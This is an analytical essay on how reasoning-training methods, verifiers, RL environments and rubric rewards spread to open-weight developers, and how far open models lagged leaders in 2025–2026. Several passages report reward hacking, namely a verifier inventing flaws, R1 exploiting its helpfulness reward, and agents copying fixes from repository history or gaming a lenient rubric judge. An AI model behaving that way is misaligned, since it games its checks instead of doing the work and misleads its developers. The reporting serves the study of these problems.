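o1's results fit this order. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, o1 gained most in fields with verifiable answers. ARC Prize noted that o1 scored surprisingly low on professional law compared with mathematics and logic.

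### Exact checks and slow ones

The rules of Go identify the winner of every game correctly, but this does not guarantee sound play in positions that self-play rarely produces. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo tricks it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation spent on KataGo, yet the attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. After KataGo had practised on such positions, it never lost to the original attacker, but further training brought the attacker's win rate back up to 92%. Neither nine rounds of alternating attack and defence nor a different network design solved the problem. Tseng and colleagues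 suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because playing only against an opponent of equal strength and the same style gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

In mathematics, a fixed check still rewards a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. This does not make the training harder to copy, since everyone who uses the check has the same problem.

Software engineering has automatic checks too, but they are slow. R1's training questions included 8,000 bugs from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. But the slow checks limited how much DeepSeek trained on such tasks, and R1 improved less on them as a result. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model scored about 41 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, but only seven points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair.

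R1 and o1 both scored about 49% on SWE-bench Verified, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model from Anthropic, scored 50.8%. R1's tie with o1 is therefore weaker evidence about copying here than in mathematics, where both models scored far higher than ordinary chat models.

### Models that judge proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. Lean, a proof-checking program, can check only proofs written in its own language, but most mathematicians write in ordinary prose. For a new model published in November 2025, DeepSeek trained another model to check its proofs.

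Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians marked a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's flaws and gives it a mark. If the expert's mark is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

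1 − |s′ − s|

Under this formula, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark but inventing the flaws. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians mark the verifier's reports as well, and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the mark. When DeepSeek added this judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

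The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work:

reward = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

If the model writes a worthless proof, it scores 0 for claiming the proof is perfect and 0.24 for reporting that the proof fails and correctly identifying the flaws. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1, so the model does best by finding and repairing its own mistakes before it finishes.

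As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. DeepSeek generated many reports on each proof and accepted a criticism only if most of the meta-verifier's readings confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human marking entirely.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. The model's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of easier problems is less convincing, because DeepSeek marked those proofs with the verifier it had trained the model to score well on.

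The competition results also took a great deal of computation. For each of the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reports on each, or 4,096 reports before it revised anything. It could then do up to 16 rounds of revision.

A group copying this method needs mathematicians at the start, a strong base model and much more computation than checking final answers does. It also faces a risk that Go programmers did not. DeepSeek's proof writer started as a copy of the verifier, so the two may miss the same errors, and training would then reward proofs that contain them.

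### Simulated workplaces

For longer tasks, developers build training environments that a model can act in, such as a code repository or a copy of a travel website. Each task also has an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a grader that scores the result.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment startups and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter. Their article gives these prices:

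| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1's reasoning stage would buy between about 150 and 1,500 such tasks. R1 trained on more than 80,000 reasoning questions. Many came from existing examinations and programming contests, so most of the work of preparing them was already done.

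Buyers may still find expensive tasks worthwhile, because a badly made task wastes the money spent training on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes this argument using the price of xAI's Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens. An attempt at a difficult task averaged about 100,000 tokens, or $1.50, so 320 attempts during training would cost $480. Mechanize expected the cost per task to rise about fivefold within a year, to about $2,400. But Mechanize sells tasks, and the real cost of computation may be much lower because Grok 4's price includes whatever profit xAI makes.

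The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking. A model asked to repair a program may search the web for the solution, or look through the project's later history and copy the repair. Builders usually need many attempts to close such loopholes. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, so that it has some successes to learn from.

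One founder said that hiring experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another researcher complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. So a follower could buy thousands of tasks and still end up with a poor training set.

The market for training environments has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 sellers and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

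Investors were still funding new suppliers in 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs' backers included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs.

### Writing and advice

A program cannot test whether a piece of writing or medical advice works by running it. DeepSeek trained its reward model for general helpfulness on pairs of answers ranked by DeepSeek-V3. It kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not simply favour long ones.

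R1 still learned to exploit this reward. In one training run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. Its researchers wrote that scaling up reinforcement learning remained an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

The final stage raised R1's score from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, a similar test. But language models judge the answers on both tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it ranked answers for the reward model. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write answers that such judges score highly. R1's shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, suggests that at least part of the gain was real.

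A more recent approach is to split the judgement into a rubric, a checklist written for each question. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, using a reference answer as a guide. One version of the reward is

r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, an answer that misses only one essential criterion earns 2/3. A fixed check is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can test.

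Gunjal and colleagues tested several versions on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The best model, whose judge read the whole rubric and then gave each answer a single mark, scored 35.9%. A model whose judge gave an overall mark without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%. The version that used rubrics written by people did about as well as the best, at 34.8%, but the one that used rubrics generated without a reference answer scored only 32.0%.

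This method is easy to copy. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single machine with eight processors, used OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and released about 40,000 questions with rubrics. It is less clear that copying the method would produce a better model.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, Scale AI, examined this problem. The researchers again used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared its decisions with those of three much stronger models. Early in training on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. By the end, all three rejected 65%. GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, and the model being trained produced such answers increasingly often. The trained model's HealthBench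 score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

With a stronger judge, the rate of wrong credit stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench scores kept rising. But the rubrics were incomplete. When strong models graded with the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same models judged overall quality without it, they chose the answers the model gave before training 78.4% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

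Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it can go wrong. The exact percentages are uncertain, since models did the judging and each experiment used a single training run. Training on rubrics does not always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written rubrics raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795 and made answers a third shorter. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and the answers still failed some factual criteria.

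Researchers have tried several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty rubrics before training begins. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check definite details, such as a time or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and leaves only the remaining criteria to a judge. This narrows the part of the reward that the model being trained can exploit, but questions of judgement still depend on another model's opinion.

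### Whether private environments are hard to copy

o1's secrecy did not protect OpenAI for long, because others could work out the recipe and find their own questions. Environments might protect a leader better. A competitor can infer from a model's abilities that its developer trained it on spreadsheets, but this does not provide the thousands of tasks and tested graders. Developers are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the case for such a lasting advantage comes from Mercor, which sells environments and so has an interest in making it.

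The prices suggest a weaker barrier. Many environments are sold without exclusive rights, so a follower can buy the same product as the leader. Exclusive rights cost more, but that doesn't prove they keep competitors out, since a supplier giving up four other customers would charge about five times as much anyway. One copy of an application can also support hundreds of tasks. Even $1 billion a year on environments would be small beside the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain say OpenAI is projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

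Followers can also use public environments. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025) describes an open collection that the company Prime Intellect launched in August 2025. The company offers bounties for new environments, including ones based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research tasks. Such environments are useful for practice, but a public benchmark is a poor substitute for a carefully tested copy of business software. Free environments also do not reduce the cost of a serious training run, which the same article puts at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

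Developers behind the leaders may not need a grader. If another model can produce successful examples, they can train on those, as many groups did with R1's solutions. One founder told Barber and Denain that such developers tend to be more interested in this kind of training than in large-scale reinforcement learning. It saves them much of the cost of building reliable rewards, but it requires a model that can already do the task.

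For popular software, private environments mostly add expense and delay for followers. Specialised work is harder to copy because few people can write the tasks or recognise a good result. A follower also cannot buy the records of how a leader's customers use its products. The coding company Cursor can use such data to build training tasks. ARC Prize warned in January 2025 that developers with the most paying customers could gain a growing advantage, since those customers pay for the computation that produces new training data. The size of that advantage depends on how often a developer can tell whether the model did what the customer wanted.

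## Whether open models stayed close to the leader in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition in 2017, and after AlphaZero appeared that December, the level of play that other developers were trying to match barely changed. Leela Zero's volunteers could spend years generating games, because a program that could beat top professionals in 2018 could still beat them in 2020.

R1's tie with the best model on sale lasted little more than two months. By the end of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed o1 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out, and released it on 16 April, 117 days after the announcement, according to Epoch AI's list of models.

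The leaders had also sped up. Since o1-preview, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A follower now has to gain 14 points a year to stay the same number of months behind. After R1, the followers could have stayed close to the leaders or fallen further behind.

### Estimates of the lag

Most published estimates start from an open-weight model's score and measure how long ago a closed model, one available only through its developer's service, first scored as high.

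In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the leader by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its four-month average for early 2026, equal to 8 points on its index, is little evidence of a widening gap, because it falls within the earlier confidence interval and the method had changed. The new estimate averaged over days rather than levels of ability, so it also counted the time since the latest open release.

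The four-month figure is also lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so it can count as level with models that outscored it. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is about seven months, which is closer to the six months Epoch AI calculated under a stricter rule.

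Epoch AI also found that the gap had briefly disappeared before R1. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning training reopened the gap that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

Estimates based on another index show open models steadily catching up. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index's June 2026 scores to calculate the lag of each open model that had beaten all earlier open ones. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

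The newest measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a version of the company's index designed for comparisons over time, and counted from the first public closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open weights:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 71 |
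| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

After an open model is released, its lag behind the leader keeps growing until the next open model arrives. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and 29 days later the model was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

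In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that old tests become too easy, so they compared each period's models on tests typical of that period. On their reasoning tests, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1, on a scale where the period's best model scores 100. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The next period's tests covered long tasks such as software engineering and web research. On these, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six.

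Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with every period. Three periods are little evidence for such a rule, and the result depends on which models they pair. A drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 cuts the time by nearly half, but a drop from 8.5 to 6 cuts it by less than a third.

The gap between open models and the leader was smaller in mid-2024 on Epoch AI's index, and in 2026 on the Artificial Analysis indexes, than it was when R1 was released. Open models have stayed close since R1, usually two to eight months behind, but estimates differ on whether the gap is shrinking.

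### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to lag depended on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it in five fields and found it similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made a Chinese model look weak.

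The next table gives the lag in months for three open models. The last column covers short hacking tasks, from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2. The figures for Kimi K3 are from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

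| Model | Intelligence Index | Epoch AI's index | CAISI's tests | UK AISI's short cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | – | 8 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | – | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 | 4.4–5.3 | – | – |

Every model looks closest to the leader on the Intelligence Index. According to scaling01, tests of tool use and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and it doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model, so a high score on an easy benchmark counts for less. Epoch AI had not yet rated Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a provisional score from early results.

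An index built from recent tests can also misrank older models. yaroslavvb warns that the Intelligence Index relies on today's hard tests, on which early models score so low that their order is partly noise. On that index, DeepSeek-V3 equalled Claude 3 Opus from March 2024, which produces the record lag of 9.8 months. But Epoch AI scored V3 higher, at 132.3 to Claude 3 Opus's 126.8. The first closed models clearly ahead of V3 in Epoch AI's list are o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out three and a half months before V3. The Intelligence Index may therefore exaggerate how much the gap has narrowed since V3.

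In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) predicted that date by extending the trend on the Intelligence Index until the lag reached zero. He then repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures from the company behind the index. The average lag across those measures had stayed just under five months. On the predicted day, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

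Public tests tend to overstate how good open models are. A developer can practise on tasks that closely resemble a published benchmark, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, since their models do worse on private tests. CAISI's results in software engineering fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both. Programs mark both tests, so unreliable judges cannot explain the difference. But PortBench may also be harder, and a harder test separates strong models better, so practice on public tests may not explain the whole difference.

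Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on 19 of 35 benchmarks. scaling01 points out that 24 of those 35 benchmarks tested vision or tool use and none tested long documents, hacking or serious mathematics.

Unreleased models make the true lag longer than any of these estimates. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview, a model at about the level of Fable 5, from 24 February 2026, but Fable 5 didn't become generally available until June. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay between training and general release at 114 days, assuming Mythos finished training in mid-February. If Anthropic held Claude Fable 5.1 back as long, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 178 days behind it at release instead of 64, minus any time Moonshot held its own model back.

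Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that release delays are probably the main reason Chinese developers look so close, because they keep raising their benchmark scores during the months American companies spend on testing. But these delays are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, so longer waits do not explain why the public lag shrank on some indexes.

A backward count also does not show how long followers will take to reach the current leader. In July 2026, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about eight and a half months after that model's April announcement, with a likely range of 7 to 10.6 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out just under seven months after the announcement and scored above Fable 5 on the index Raschka used. Moonshot may therefore have matched Mythos Preview slightly earlier than forecast, but the forecast used Epoch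 AI's index, and nobody has compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview on that index.

### Whether skills with checkable answers spread faster

The comparison with Go suggests that followers should be closest where a program can check the answer. R1 fits this pattern, since it matched the full o1 in mathematics 46 days after o1's release but lagged by 130 days on the broader index. OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini 130 days before R1, so one of those two weaker models already equalled R1 overall. DeepSeek did not reach o1's level until May 2025 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, which included Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

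CAISI's results from 2026 seem to show the same pattern:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

But a program can check the answers in all five rows. It can compare a finished puzzle with the solution, run a rewritten program, or confirm that a hacker has found a hidden piece of text. The last three gaps are not small, so having answers that are easy to check is not enough to keep followers close to the leader.

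The tie in mathematics is also less informative than it looks, because both models score about 96%, too close to the maximum for the test to reveal a lag. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Hacking is a useful case because success is easy to check but takes many steps. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the leader on short tasks. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

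The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, which ranked third on the Intelligence Index. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 real browser flaws, while the best models did so on 20. The length and difficulty of a task therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether a program can check the result.

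Sources also disagree on whether open models lag further in hacking than in overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives GLM-5.3 a longer lag in hacking than Epoch AI's four-month average for overall ability, but that average rises to six months under the stricter rule. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind in hacking and six overall. UK AISI's results suggest that the lag in hacking has shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

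Results on vision tasks do not distinguish between the two explanations either. In September 2026 Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of partly assembled furniture. Weak image understanding could cause that lag whether or not a program can check the answers.

A comparable figure for the lag is missing for work that no program can check. Nearly all benchmarks have definite answers, because that makes them easy to mark. WebDev Arena, where people choose between web pages made by different models, is an exception. Kimi K3 beat every other model there, including Fable 5, which counts against the prediction. But Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests.

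The data are therefore not enough to determine whether checkable skills spread faster. To find out, someone would have to test open and closed models repeatedly over several years on new, private tasks of similar length and difficulty, some checked automatically and some marked by experts.

### Computing power, distillation and export controls

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Its more speculative estimates for closed models are roughly 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 (148.2 against 147.4) about six and a half months after Grok 4's release. If the estimates are right, Moonshot reached that level with little more than a hundredth of xAI's computation. Better training methods must have made up the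 difference, and a follower also avoids some of the leader's failed experiments.

Computing power still affects how closely developers can follow the leader. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. An open model near the top of the index is also no longer necessarily cheap. Epoch AI put R1 at a thirtieth of o1's price, but according to Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 cost roughly a dollar per task, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 4 cents.

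Distillation could also keep followers close to the leader. scaling01 writes that Anthropic has repeatedly found Chinese companies attempting to distil its models on a large scale. Those companies have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since sometime between August and October 2025. scaling01 acknowledges that this timing is weak evidence of distillation, since the companies may have tuned their models for the tests in the index.

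Distillation also involves a delay, because a follower cannot collect a model's answers until it has access to the model. This would produce a persistent lag of a few months, roughly matching the estimates. However, independent rediscovery would produce a similar pattern, so the length of the lag is not enough to determine how much followers copied.

Chinese companies developed nearly all the leading open models of 2025 and 2026, so US export controls on chips may limit the spread of reasoning training. Overseas data centres had let these companies use Nvidia's chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

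Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Longer intervals would widen the average lag even if every new model were as close to the leader as before. If a developer's models are L months behind at release and it releases one every T months, the average lag over time is

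L + T/2

If open models are two months behind the leader at release, doubling the interval between releases from six months to twelve raises their average lag from five months to eight. Less computing power would probably also make the new models weaker, which would increase the lag at release.

None of the estimates covers this yet. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 15 days before the rule took effect, and much of the training for any model released in the next few months will have happened before then. Other developers could also fill the gaps between Moonshot's releases, though the rule applies to Z.ai and DeepSeek too.

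American open models limit how far the overall lag can grow. By Raschka's count, the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leader on 3 December 2026. If Chinese companies had released nothing in 2026, anyone could still have downloaded a model about six months behind the best one on sale, provided that Amazon did not depend on Chinese models to build Ergo.
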